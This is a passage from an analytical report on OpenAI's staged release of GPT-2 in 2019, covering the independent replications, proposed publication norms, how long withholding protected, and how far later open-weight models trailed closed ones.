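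Some of the theory's assumptions fit well. Any group with the weights could publish them without asking anyone, and could not take them back. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this an "access ratchet", meaning that access to a technology can increase but generally cannot decrease again. Only Leahy and the Brown researchers explained themselves at length, and both argued from the public good. But they may also have wanted recognition, and companies had commercial reasons to publish or to hold back, so the assumption of pure altruism fits only roughly.

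Developers set their release limits by looking at what others had published. OpenAI said that Hugging Face and Grover's developers had explicitly adopted staged approaches similar to its own. AI21 Labs, an AI start-up, announced a text generator called HAIM that summer and released only a 345-million-parameter version, pointing out that this matched the size of the public versions of GPT-2 and Grover. The fact that several groups could build a GPT-2 made these developers more cautious, but it led the Brown group to conclude that holding back was pointless.

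The theory also assumes that an action has the same value whoever takes it. This was false in 2019 because the models differed so much in quality. Releasing Leahy's weak copy in July would have added little to what people could already download. Only a group with a strong model could have made OpenAI's withholding ineffective, and OpenAI did not say how many of the five or more groups it counted had one. If six groups each have a 10 per cent chance of publishing, the chance of at least one release is 47 per cent. If only two of them have a strong model, the chance of a strong model being released is 19 per cent. Counting replications without testing them therefore overstates the risk.

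The groups' decisions were also spread over time. Each time OpenAI published a larger version without much sign of misuse, the remaining step to the full model became smaller and looked safer. By August the true value of a release was probably closer to zero than it had seemed in February. If it was exactly zero, then under the theory there was a 97 per cent chance that at least one of five parties would act, and the release would do no net harm. The Brown release is therefore what the theory would predict for an almost harmless model, and it is not evidence that the curse did damage in this case.

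A vote among the replicators would have been hard to hold, and it would not have been neutral. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who disapprove of an action may never acquire the ability to take it, so a vote limited to those who can act leaves them out. Researchers who shared OpenAI's worries had less reason to spend months rebuilding GPT-2. People who would suffer from automated spam and abuse also had a stake in the decision, but hardly any of them could train a language model.

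### What a would-be releaser could do

Several proposals since 2019 are relevant to what someone should do after replicating a model that another laboratory is withholding. Together they suggest four steps: notify the laboratory privately, wait, publish the reasons for and against release, and ask outsiders to review the decision.

In computer security, it is standard for someone who finds a flaw in a program to tell its maker privately first, so that the maker can repair it before criminals learn of it. The Partnership on AI found this practice hard to apply to AI. If researchers discover how to make convincing fake video, they have no maker to warn, because the weakness is in human eyesight. Someone who replicated GPT-2 could at least write to OpenAI, though notice is useful only if somebody answers. OpenAI answered Leahy but not the Brown group.

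Solaiman and colleagues recommended permanent channels of communication between AI organisations, because the effect of publishing a model often depends on what others publish. They accepted that organisations have legitimate reasons to keep unfinished work private, and asked laboratories to experiment. In August, OpenAI had said such talks were difficult because they meant discussing proprietary systems candidly, and because it was unclear whom to contact at another organisation or what procedure to follow. The channels would have helped OpenAI learn how many rivals it had. They were less suited to the people whose replication efforts had put pressure on OpenAI, since an undergraduate working in a computer lab would not normally be included in a channel between companies.

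Ovadya and Whittlestone list several options besides staged release for deciding how long to wait. In a timed release, the developer sets a date in advance, which gives others time to prepare and limits the delay. With periodic evaluation, the developer reconsiders at intervals, for example every two months. This suits cases where nobody knows how long defences will take, but outsiders cannot tell when the withholding will end. In an evented release, the developer waits for something to happen elsewhere, such as another group replicating the work.

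Evented release can go wrong when several developers adopt it, even if it sounds reasonable for one. Suppose two groups each promise to publish once someone else has replicated the model. As soon as each learns that the other has succeeded, both publish, although neither wanted to be first and both could have kept the model private. A false claim of replication could also trigger publication. A laboratory that followed this rule in June 2019 might have published its full-size model because of Leahy's announcement, a week before he learned how weak his copy was. Under a safer rule, a developer would wait until another group had published a model and tests had shown it to be comparable.

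If a developer publishes its reasons for releasing a model before the release, other people can find mistakes in them while the decision can still be changed. The Partnership on AI suggests that researchers consider, among other things, how likely another group is to make the same discovery and how soon. In 2019 a developer could not answer this alone because the other groups were keeping quiet, so a public argument for release would have had to rely on a guess. Open discussion also carries a risk. Ovadya and Whittlestone warn that describing a possible misuse can draw the attention of people who had not thought of it.

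Ovadya and Whittlestone suggest modeling outside review on the boards that approve medical experiments, which examine each proposal separately and involve independent experts. They also recommend bodies to coordinate disclosure, like the emergency response teams in computer security, and a shared system for vetting people who ask for access. At the time, researchers often had to check such requests themselves by searching the web. The Partnership on AI proposed a pool of advisers bound by confidentiality agreements, including security experts, social scientists and representatives of affected communities. According to the theory, such outsiders would be useful because they are less likely to share the builder's errors and have not spent months working on the result.

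Researchers who wait to publish also risk losing credit to someone faster. The Partnership on AI suggested that they could publish a cryptographic hash of their paper, a short code computed from the text. The hash doesn't reveal the contents, but it can later prove that the paper existed when the hash was published. A builder like Leahy could easily have done this, but it would have proved only that he had written a paper, not that his model worked.

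All these steps are voluntary, so some researchers may ignore an agreement that others keep, and gain an advantage by it. Ovadya and Whittlestone called this the "defector problem". They did not claim to have solved it, and they avoided endorsing any particular release policy. They hoped only that careful release could slow the spread of harmful uses enough to give defenders time.

### What became of the proposals

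In early March 2019, soon after OpenAI's announcement, the Partnership on AI and OpenAI held a dinner for members of the AI community to discuss whether reviewing research before publication could work (Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, 2019, *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*). In June the two organisations started a joint project on publication norms. Later that year Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, called OpenAI a "norm entrepreneur" and said it had already influenced others.

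Solaiman and colleagues wrote in November that some members of the Partnership were trying out procedures based on the project. Salesforce had used one in deciding to publish its language model, CTRL. A steering committee from the Partnership was helping Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon design a competition for detecting fake video. In both cases companies were reviewing their own plans. Neither case involved the harder situation in which one group is about to publish what another is withholding.

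In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required authors to add a statement on the broader impact of their work, and in 2021 it introduced a checklist. These requirements apply to papers submitted to the conference, so they would not have covered the blog posts in which Leahy and the Brown group announced their models.

The joint project's main result was the Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, published in May 2021. It makes six recommendations. Researchers should report more about their work and discuss its consequences openly. Research leaders should review risks earlier and praise people who point them out. Conferences should consider how well authors have examined the consequences of their work and set up a separate review for risky papers. Researchers should also state how much computing power they used, partly because this indicates what others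 would need to train a similar model. Including that figure in the GPT-2 paper would have helped outsiders estimate how many other groups could replicate the model.

The recommendations contain no waiting period before publishing a model that another laboratory is withholding, and no procedure for notifying that laboratory. The Partnership only encouraged the field to explore an advisory body like the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises on the publication of risky biological research in the United States. It admitted that a national board could not cover a global field and that the biosecurity board's influence was uncertain. The biosecurity board had once recommended removing parts of some research before publication, but reversed itself after receiving a revised manuscript, so nobody learned whether the researchers would have complied. Two years after GPT-2, the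 Partnership also wrote that AI "lacks common norms for responsible publication and deployment", and that one organisation's actions sometimes appeared to conflict with another's.

The project's web page lists ways a lack of coordination could cause harm. In one, a competitor takes advantage of a developer's delay to launch a similar system without protections. In another, an organisation withholds part of its research, and a student uses the published parts to rebuild the system and makes it public. The page includes questions that such a student could work through, but a panel of experts to advise the student is still only a suggestion. In September 2026 the Partnership still described these resources as "works-in-progress".

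## How long GPT-2 stayed withheld and what the delay achieved

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and released the full-size model's weights on 5 November, 264 days later. For the last 75 of those days, anyone could download the Brown group's replication instead.

| Date in 2019 | Days since the announcement | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 0 | OpenAI announces GPT-2 and releases the smallest version |
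| May | 76 to 106 | OpenAI releases the 355-million-parameter version; Grover's developers present a model of GPT-2's full size |
| 6 June | 112 | Leahy announces his full-size model |
| 13 June | 119 | Leahy decides not to publish it |
| 13 August | 180 | NVIDIA announces a model with 8.3 billion parameters |
| 20 August | 187 | OpenAI releases the 774-million-parameter version |
| 22 August | 189 | The Brown group publishes OpenGPT-2 |
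| September | 199 to 228 | Salesforce publishes CTRL, with 1.63 billion parameters |
| 5 November | 264 | OpenAI releases the full-size model |

The June dates come from Leahy's posts. The August dates are less certain, and their order matters because OpenAI wrote in its August post that nobody had yet published a full-size model. LLM Reference's *New AI Models* (2019), an online catalogue, dates the 774-million-parameter version to 20 August. But it also lists a 20-billion-parameter NVIDIA model for that month, more than twice the size of the one NVIDIA announced, so its entries need checking.

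Other documents support this order. Gokaslan and colleagues mention the 774-million-parameter release in their announcement of OpenGPT-2, so OpenGPT-2 must have come later. Solaiman and colleagues date the announcement to August. If both dates in the table are right, OpenAI's statement was out of date after two days.

### When the withholding ended

How long the withholding lasted depends on whom OpenAI wanted to keep from having the model. A government or a well-funded propaganda operation could train its own, so for them the delay lasted only until they had the skill and a working program. Grover's developers presented their model in May after two weeks of training, so they must have had both by 17 May, 92 days after OpenAI's announcement. Some large companies could probably have started sooner. Leahy's announcement on day 112 is a poor measure of the delay because his model matched GPT-2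 only in size.

People who could use a model but not train one had to wait a little over six months, until 22 August. Researchers who needed OpenAI's own weights, for example to test a detector on genuine GPT-2 text, had to wait nearly nine months unless OpenAI accepted them as partners.

Withholding GPT-2 therefore provided less than 264 days of protection. The protection lasted about three months or less against the most capable abusers and about six months against everyone else.

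### What other developers published and held back

Several other developers had to decide in 2019 what to do with a large language model.

| Developer | Published | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| University of Washington and Allen Institute (Grover) | Code and the smaller models | The largest model, except for approved researchers |
| Hugging Face | A chatbot demonstration based on GPT-2 | Its large GPT-2 model |
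| AI21 Labs (HAIM) | A 345-million-parameter version | Anything larger |
| NVIDIA | Training code | The 8.3-billion-parameter model, which it did not offer for download |
| Salesforce (CTRL) | All its trained CTRL models | Nothing |

Grover's developers followed OpenAI's example most closely while disagreeing with much of its reasoning. Rowan Zellers, who led the work, gave his reasons in *Why We Released Grover*, a 2019 essay in the online magazine The Gradient. He thought the models of the time were too weak and too hard to control to do significant damage. He put the cost of training the largest Grover at $35,000, and argued that a serious adversary would spend more and train something bigger. He also argued that researchers needed the weights to study attacks and defences, and complained that OpenAI had shown journalists its best model while researchers working on defences at first got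 only a weaker one.

These are arguments for publishing everything, but the team gave its largest model only to researchers who applied, and by then more than 30 groups had received it. Zellers was unhappy with this arrangement too. Checking every applicant took a lot of time, and his team had set the rules "in a completely unilateral way", so another laboratory with a larger model might choose different ones. He suggested that developers first publish the code of a smaller model and let reviewers vote on whether to release the rest.

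Solaiman and colleagues pointed out that sharing a model with more groups also makes a leak more likely. If each recipient has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the file through theft or carelessness, the chance of at least one leak is 4 per cent with OpenAI's four partners and 26 per cent with 30 groups.

NVIDIA wanted to show how to split a large model among its graphics chips. Bryan Catanzaro of NVIDIA announced the company's 8.3-billion-parameter model on Twitter on 13 August, in a message that Packt Hub's *NVIDIA's latest breakthroughs in conversational AI* (2019) reproduced. According to NVIDIA's *MegatronLM*, the model trained on 512 chips and reached a perplexity of 10.81 on WikiText-103, where lower scores are better. NVIDIA's 2.5-billion-parameter model scored 12.68, and OpenAI's best score was 17.48. By the end of the summer, NVIDIA had models that did better than the withheld GPT-2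 on a test OpenAI had used.

NVIDIA published its code so that others could reproduce and extend the work, but only organisations with hundreds of expensive chips could use it to build a model of that size. NVIDIA did not offer the weights. It gave no reason and did not discuss misuse, so it may have been following OpenAI's lead or may have seen no need to publish them.

Salesforce, a business software company, took the opposite course. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) describe a model that they trained for about two weeks on 256 of Google's TPU cores, and call it the largest language model anyone had released. Whether it was larger than GPT-2 depends on which parameters are counted. CTRL's vocabulary has roughly 250,000 tokens, so its vocabulary table has some 320 million parameters, four times as many as GPT-2's. Its layers have about 1.3 billion, slightly fewer than GPT-2's.

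CTRL's main novelty was its control codes, labels that a user puts at the start of a text to set its style and subject. Given the code for product reviews and a rating of 1.0, the model writes an angry one-star review. Given an invented CNN-style web address containing a date and a topic, it writes a matching news story. GPT-2 needed further training to write reviews to order, while CTRL could do so as soon as a user downloaded it. CTRL also weakened one of Zellers's reassurances, since he had argued that propagandists needed more control over a model's output than existing generators gave them.

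Before Salesforce published CTRL, experts from the Partnership on AI reviewed the release, and the Salesforce team worked through scenarios of how people might abuse the model. The team added a code of conduct, which it admitted had no legal force, and an e-mail address where users could report what they were doing with CTRL. It also planned to monitor how people used the model after release.

OpenAI's example influenced some developers, probably including the three that published only smaller models or demonstrations. But no developer had to follow it, and the Brown group and Salesforce each released a model of roughly full size before OpenAI had finished its staged release.

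### Whether the replications caused the November release

In November, OpenAI acknowledged that other developers had released larger models since August, but wrote that it had "continued with our original staged release plan" to give the field a complete test case.

The dates mostly support this. In the August post, written before OpenGPT-2 appeared, OpenAI had already said it planned to release the full-size model in a few months. It then waited 77 days, not much less than the gaps between its earlier releases. If the Brown group's model had panicked OpenAI or made it give up on withholding, OpenAI would probably have published in late August or September.

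Calling the plan "original" is questionable, however, because in February OpenAI had promised only to discuss the matter again in six months. Its intention to release the full model soon is clearly documented from August, when it already knew of several replications. Those replications may have influenced the plan even if OpenGPT-2 did not.

In their November report, Solaiman and colleagues ruled out "security through obscurity" because others could replicate GPT-2. They based this on OpenAI's own disclosures rather than on anything the Brown group had done, so the argument had applied since February. It explains why OpenAI could not expect to withhold the model for good, but not why OpenAI should stop withholding it in November rather than three months earlier or later.

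The two statements are therefore compatible. OpenAI probably released the model when it had intended to, and the replications probably made little difference to the date. But they made continued withholding less effective. In August, OpenAI had said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, might still change its plan. If a partner had found in October that the full-size model was far more dangerous than anyone had thought, OpenAI could have cancelled the release, but people would still have had OpenGPT-2 and CTRL. After 22 August, the staged release was useful mainly as practice for a more dangerous model.

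### What OpenAI learned while it waited

OpenAI used the delay to have four universities and institutes study its models. Under its standard agreement, partners could use the model only for approved research, had to report every four weeks, and had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. They also needed written approval to publish, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. There is no sign that OpenAI suppressed anything, but its control over the work meant the studies were not fully independent.

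The finding that mattered most to the release came from a follow-up study by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, whose earlier surveys had found the two largest models about equally convincing. They asked people to judge the clarity, accuracy and believability of news stories written by GPT-2, and combined the answers into a credibility score out of 10.

| Model | Credibility score | Gain over the next smaller model |
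|---|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | 6.07 | |
| 774 million | 6.72 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 | 0.19 |

Each step roughly doubles the number of parameters, but the second adds less than a third as much credibility as the first. Larger models made fewer factual mistakes, but Kreps and McCain thought this added little credibility because readers cared more about whether a story was plausible and often explained the mistakes away. OpenAI wrote that the small final gain made it more inclined to release the full-size model.

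This is reasonable evidence about the last step, with two reservations. The gain came mainly from the model's best texts rather than its average ones, so a propagandist who picked the best of many outputs might benefit more than the scores suggest. The comparison also starts from a model that OpenAI had made public in August, and measured from the 355-million-parameter model, the gain is 0.84. If a developer compares each release only with the previous one, it can approve a series of small increases that add up to a large one.

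In the second main study, terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist. They examined the most distinctive words in each version's output and how its texts grouped by topic, and concluded that the models could produce propaganda consistent with each ideology. This confirmed that the misuse OpenAI feared was possible, but did not show that anyone was attempting it.

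They also found that Grover flagged little of this text as machine-written. But it hardly ever flagged human writing, so if investigators could tell which posts came from the same network of accounts, even a few flagged posts would be good reason to suspect that network.

Detection as a whole fell short of what OpenAI thought necessary. In August it had estimated that a platform would need a detector that was 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate. Its own was about 95 per cent accurate, which meant at least 50 times as many errors as that standard allows, and OpenAI noted that publishing it would also help people evade it. The nine months produced a better understanding of the problem and some useful tools, but no working defence.

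Solaiman and colleagues hoped that the delay had also given the public time to learn to "mistrust everything they read a little more". Nobody seems to have measured whether it did, but Kreps and McCain's respondents were still quite credulous, which is a reason to doubt that it did. Most people who read news online had probably never heard of GPT-2, so a few months' delay could hardly have taught them to be careful.

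The delay most clearly benefited researchers and other developers, who got survey results, a large set of GPT-2 outputs and a template agreement. OpenAI could have obtained much of this after an immediate release, because more outsiders could have studied the model, but it could not then have used the results to decide whether to release it.

### Why the lack of misuse is weak evidence

OpenAI reported in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". This alone does not support the conclusion that withholding the model worked, or that it was never necessary.

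If OpenAI saw no misuse of GPT-2, that would not show whether the delay had prevented any. OpenAI would have seen none if several spammers had wanted the full-size model in March and given up because they could not get it, but also if no spammer had been interested. Telling the two cases apart would require knowing what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February, which nobody can observe.

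OpenAI's monitoring of public forums could also miss governments and sophisticated criminals. Solaiman and colleagues knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but did not say what for. Text that fools its readers is hard for investigators to find too. If there had been five separate operations and monitoring caught one in ten, OpenAI would still have had a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) of detecting none.

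The forums may also have become quieter for reasons unrelated to the withholding. Discussion of misusing GPT-2 had declined by mid-May, and OpenAI thought press coverage of its announcement had prompted that discussion. If so, warning the public had briefly attracted the people OpenAI was worried about.

Events after 22 August offer a better test. If many unskilled abusers had been waiting for a full-size model, some should have turned to OpenGPT-2 or CTRL. OpenAI checked again before its November release and found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code or documentation. This suggests that withholding the model had not been stopping many people from abusing it. The evidence is modest because 75 days is a short time to build a spam operation and some potential abusers may not have known that OpenGPT-2 existed.

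### Clark's assessment in 2024

A later assessment supports the same conclusion. Five years after the decision, Jack Clark, who had helped write OpenAI's report, wrote in his newsletter that all the malicious uses OpenAI had listed did occur, but mostly with much better systems that came out much later (Clark 2024, *Import AI 375*). He also thought that they had so far mattered less than OpenAI expected. If he is right, the full-size GPT-2 was too weak to be of much use to abusers, and withholding it for nine months prevented little harm. He gave no figures for misuse, but his judgement is more credible because he had reason to defend the decision and did not.

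Clark thought OpenAI had gone wrong by asking what an evil version of itself would do with the model, since few organisations had comparable skill and money. Abuse became common only when companies offered simple interfaces, such as ChatGPT, that anybody could use. Solaiman and colleagues had warned in 2019 that an easy interface could let unskilled people misuse language models, and that nobody could predict when it would arrive. Clark thought perhaps the most disruptive use so far was filling the internet with poor text to earn money, which OpenAI had not listed.

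He also regretted that OpenAI had made strong claims with little testing. It had studied how readers reacted to machine-written news, but had not tested whether GPT-2 could help someone impersonate another person online, although the staged release lasted several months, which was enough time to do so.

He also suspected that there would have been fewer replications if OpenAI had published GPT-2, because people would have had less desire to "prove us wrong". He named OpenGPT-2, Grover and CTRL as examples.

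The suggestion fits some cases better than others. Gokaslan and Cohen set out to rebuild the model because OpenAI had not released it, and OpenAI's decision had angered Leahy. Grover's developers, however, were studying machine-written news, and Salesforce wanted a model that users could steer. Both teams had reason to build their models even if GPT-2 had been public. Publishing the weights in February might have prevented some replications, but it would also have given everyone the full-size model six months before OpenGPT-2 appeared. Clark's point is stronger as a warning that withholding later models may lead more groups to try to build them.

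The episode had also made Clark more cautious about regulation. By 2024 he was sceptical of licences for AI developers and of restrictions on large open models, because they too relied on forecasts of when a danger would arrive. He then worked at Anthropic, which such rules would affect. He still supported one proposal from OpenAI's original announcement, that governments should monitor what AI systems can do and how they spread.

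Clark's last argument was that nobody can control a technology whose price falls as fast as GPT-2's did. He started from an estimate of $50,000 for training the model in 2019 and calculated that the same job cost about $250 in 2024. Willison, commenting on Clark's essay at the time, put the price of a "GPT-2 class" model at only about $20. He may have meant one of the smaller versions, since Karpathy still needed $73 to match the full-size model in 2026.

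Clark's figures imply that the price halved about every eight months. After five years at that rate it is $250, which almost anyone can afford, so permanent withholding is hopeless. Over the nine months of OpenAI's delay, the price would have fallen only from $50,000 to about $23,000, still too much for most students. Google's free computing and the Brown group's decision to publish ended the withholding of GPT-2 in 2019, much sooner than falling costs would have.

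## How long later restricted models stayed unmatched

People who could use the full-size GPT-2 but not train it waited a little over six months for a public copy. Developers have since restricted far larger models. Outsiders can rebuild such a model from its published description, as the Brown group did with GPT-2, or match its performance with their own design, which requires no description. They can also get the model itself if someone leaks the weights. In August 2022 Stability AI, a London start-up, gave researchers the weights of Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from text, and somebody posted a copy online before the company's public release later that month.

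A leak gives others the exact model at almost no cost, so when it happens depends on how well the holders guard the file. How soon others can rebuild or match a model depends on their money, skill and computing power. Matching is now the usual route, because the developers of the strongest models no longer publish anything as detailed as the GPT-2 paper.

### GPT-3 and the attempts to rebuild it

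In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI kept the weights private and let customers use the model through an API, which sent their text to OpenAI's computers and returned the model's output.

In July 2020 Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI as an online chat group for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. An early project page, *GPT-Neo*, gives the aim as a model of GPT-3's size that would be free to everyone. By then the volunteers had run a single training step, which is one adjustment of a model's parameters, on a model with 200 billion parameters. A full training run at that size takes tens of thousands of steps, and the group never completed such a run.

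OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training text, so the volunteers collected their own, called the Pile. According to EleutherAI's history of its first year, their paper on the Pile appeared on New Year's Day 2021. The next day they announced that CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, had pledged computing power. They then published three models of increasing size, the largest with about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters.

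| Model | Developer | Parameters | Months after the GPT-3 paper | Who could download the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | EleutherAI | 2.7 billion | 10 | Anyone |
| GPT-J | EleutherAI | 6 billion | 12 | Anyone |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | 20 billion | 20 | Anyone |
| OPT-175B | Meta | 175 billion | 23 | Researchers whom Meta approved |
| BLOOM | BigScience, an international research project | 176 billion | 25 | Anyone |

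Stella Biderman of EleutherAI wrote in a statement for the US Senate that each of the group's three models was the largest open-source language model when it came out. Biderman was comparing them with other public models, not GPT-3.

Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by Rethink Priorities, covers such models up to November 2022. He counts a model as a replication only if it was trained from scratch with the original's architecture and scores within 2 per cent of the original on the same tests. Leahy's 2019 model would fall far short of this standard. Cottier found one successful replication of GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, and one attempt that had not succeeded, by EleutherAI. Some readers replied that OPT-175B was noticeably worse than GPT-3 at useful tasks. If so, GPT-3 went unmatched for longer than the 23 months between the two models.

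BLOOM resembled GPT-3 but was not a copy of it. In November 2022, two and a half years after the GPT-3 paper, Cottier was 90 per cent confident that no freely downloadable model was yet clearly better than GPT-3.

### Why GPT-3 took longer than GPT-2

Cottier names computing power as the main obstacle, followed by expertise. He estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million, roughly 280 times Karpathy's figure for GPT-2. The Brown group's grant of $50,000 in free computing would have paid for less than half a per cent of it.

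| Cottier's estimates | GPT-3, 2020 | OPT-175B, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All computing, including failed runs and experiments | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

These figures are rough. Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost between $5 million and $33 million. Much of the saving came from newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient. Meta could also use software and know-how that other groups had published since 2020.

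Money and skill can partly replace each other. Cottier thinks that with about $2 million for computing, only the best three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3, because they would have had to get nearly everything right on the first attempt. With $10 million, a team of about four people with a combined two years' experience of training large models could have afforded a few failures. A lack of training text or published methods did not hold builders back much.

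DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, already had the computing power and the staff. It trained a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper appeared. According to Cottier, it had not known that such large models were so useful or that making them larger brought predictable gains. He estimates that if OpenAI had not published its findings, another developer would have needed about six more months to discover them, with a range of one to 18 months.

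A wealthy rival therefore passed GPT-3 in seven months, while approved researchers waited 23 months for an equivalent. DeepMind did not release Gopher's weights either. Cottier counted nine other GPT-3-like models built before OPT-175B, none of which had widely available weights. He was 85 per cent confident that in the first two years every publicly known GPT-3-like model had come from a well-funded company, alone or with academic or state partners.

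Cottier also thinks developers slowed the spread by publishing late. He estimates that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier and DeepMind the Gopher paper nine months earlier, and he thinks both waited partly to delay wide access. Publishing late affects rivals who can afford to act on the paper, while withholding weights affects everyone else.

### Why Leahy helped to found EleutherAI

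In 2019 Leahy kept his GPT-2 replication private so that others would not learn to override a laboratory's safety concerns. A year later he was trying to rebuild and publish a model that OpenAI was withholding. He gave his reasons in *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, an essay on EleutherAI's blog that presents the group's shared position. InfoQ (2021), a news site for software developers, reported that Leahy posted the essay in response to worries about misuse.

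Leahy's first reason was safety research. He thought the first AI system able to transform society might be a scaled-up version of GPT-3's design. To learn how such a system could go wrong, researchers had to study large models, because some abilities appeared only in them, and they could not examine the inside of a model through an API. GPT-3 had been in use for a while without catastrophe, so he thought models of that size were safe enough to study openly.

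Leahy also argued that OpenAI did more than 99 per cent of the damage from GPT-3 by publishing the paper, which showed how simple such a model was to build. According to the essay, OpenAI itself had estimated its lead at about six months at best. Leahy expected the most dangerous 1 per cent of abusers to cause more than 99 per cent of the harm, and thought they could pay for their own models. He wrote that "just about anyone can" build such a model if volunteers on the internet could do it in their free time with donated computing.

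He also thought that delay would not make society less vulnerable to false information. He compared language models to Photoshop, which nobody had banned for making pictures easier to fake. He described the alarm about language models as close to "security theatre", because large companies lost little by putting a model behind a paid API and calling that a contribution to safety.

These last arguments resemble those in Leahy's first 2019 essay, most of which he still believed after he changed his mind about release. He also told VentureBeat that the spread of GPT-3-like models "will not be meaningfully derailed whether we release a model or not". The Brown group had reasoned the same way about GPT-2.

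Events supported him on rivals, since DeepMind took seven months and OpenAI had expected about six. They did not support the claim about "just about anyone". The volunteers stopped at 20 billion parameters, and Meta was the one to reach 175 billion. OpenAI's decision to withhold its weights kept GPT-3-class models out of small groups' hands for nearly two years.

The 99 per cent figures are guesses, and they depend on the kind of harm. As with GPT-2, public weights matter most to people who cannot train a model themselves. Cottier estimates that one capable computer science graduate could learn to run BLOOM in three months and then generate 150 million words a day for $240 in computing costs. Developing a similar model cost Meta about $6 million.

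In the essay, Leahy does not answer the 2019 argument from precedent. He could have said that OpenAI was by then selling access to GPT-3, so its restriction protected a business as well as the public, or that several companies had already built similar models. He did keep one limit from 2019. EleutherAI would not release a model of unprecedented size, say a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. But this rule lets each builder decide when caution is necessary, whereas in 2019 Leahy had deferred to another laboratory's judgement.

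### What a GPT-2-class model costs now

EleutherAI could not afford to replicate GPT-3 in 2021, but the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls quickly. The longest record of this decline is for GPT-2, because Karpathy has reproduced it several times.

In July 2024 he trained a model with GPT-2's full 1,558 million parameters. He warned that his tests of the result were not comprehensive, according to Best of AI's summary of his post, *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024). The run took 24 hours on a machine that had eight Nvidia H100 chips and rented for $28 an hour, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*.

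By January 2026 Karpathy wanted only to beat GPT-2's score on CORE, which combines 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and no longer copied its design. He succeeded with a model that had 24 layers instead of GPT-2's 48. In the note that Willison reproduced, he put the time at 3.04 hours and the cost at about $73. He and others kept improving the program. RepoPilot, an automated guide to software projects, lists a run of 1.65 hours on 14 March 2026. Apidog, a software company, gives the same time and a CORE score of 0.2626, against 0.2565 for GPT-2.

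| Date | What the run produced | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's full-size GPT-2 | 168 hours | $43,000 |
| July 2024 | A model with GPT-2's design and size | 24 hours | $672 |
| January 2026 | A different model with a slightly higher CORE score | 3.04 hours | $73 |
| March 2026 | A different model with a higher CORE score | 1.65 hours | About $40, at January's hourly price |

In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy (2026) credits faster chips, better software, a new optimiser, changes to the architecture and cleaner training text. An AI agent that searched for better settings found some of the later gains. In 2019 Leahy had to guess such settings by himself, and his guesses may have ruined his model.

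The much-quoted price of $20 is for a different experiment, in which Karpathy trained only the smallest GPT-2, a model OpenAI never withheld (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*).

From 2019 to January 2026 the cost of GPT-2's performance fell about 600-fold, or 2.5-fold a year. If that rate held for other models, a group with a fixed budget could afford a given model after

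years of waiting = ln(original cost ÷ budget) ÷ ln 2.5.

A group with a budget of $50,000 would be able to afford GPT-3's $12 million training run after six years, in 2026. Tom's Hardware puts the cost of training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at $100 million, which would mean a wait of more than eight years. Cottier's figures for GPT-3 and OPT-175B imply that costs fell at a similar rate, about 2.7-fold a year. The formula leaves out salaries and failed attempts, and it assumes that methods that make a small model cheaper to train work equally well on a huge one.

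The public has not had to wait that long for equivalents of more recent restricted models, because companies with large budgets have published their own. The wait now depends less on falling costs than on whether at least one rich developer is willing to give away its model's weights.

### How far open-weight models trail

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. To measure its lag, researchers take its score on a test and look up when the best closed model first reached that score. The lag shrank after GPT-3. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of results on a machine learning test called WeirdML, found that Meta's Llama 3 took more than a year to match GPT-4. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which works through a problem in writing before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a capable open model of this kind four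 months later, though it did not fully catch up.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged behind the leading models by an average of four months since January. It measured this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The average gap was 8 points, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The scores are uncertain. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6, but its estimated range of 148.4 to 159.3 includes GPT-5.5's score of 158.2.

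The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. To measure skill at computer attacks, the institute gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. It also had them attack simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, performed about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. On a simulated network, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. The institute had found lags of six to ten months through most of 2025.

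Later measurements disagree on whether the gap is closing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports the lag of GLM-5.3. Mozilla put the overall lag at about four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published on 3 December 2026, has the newest figures.

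| Published | Source | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability | About 3 months |
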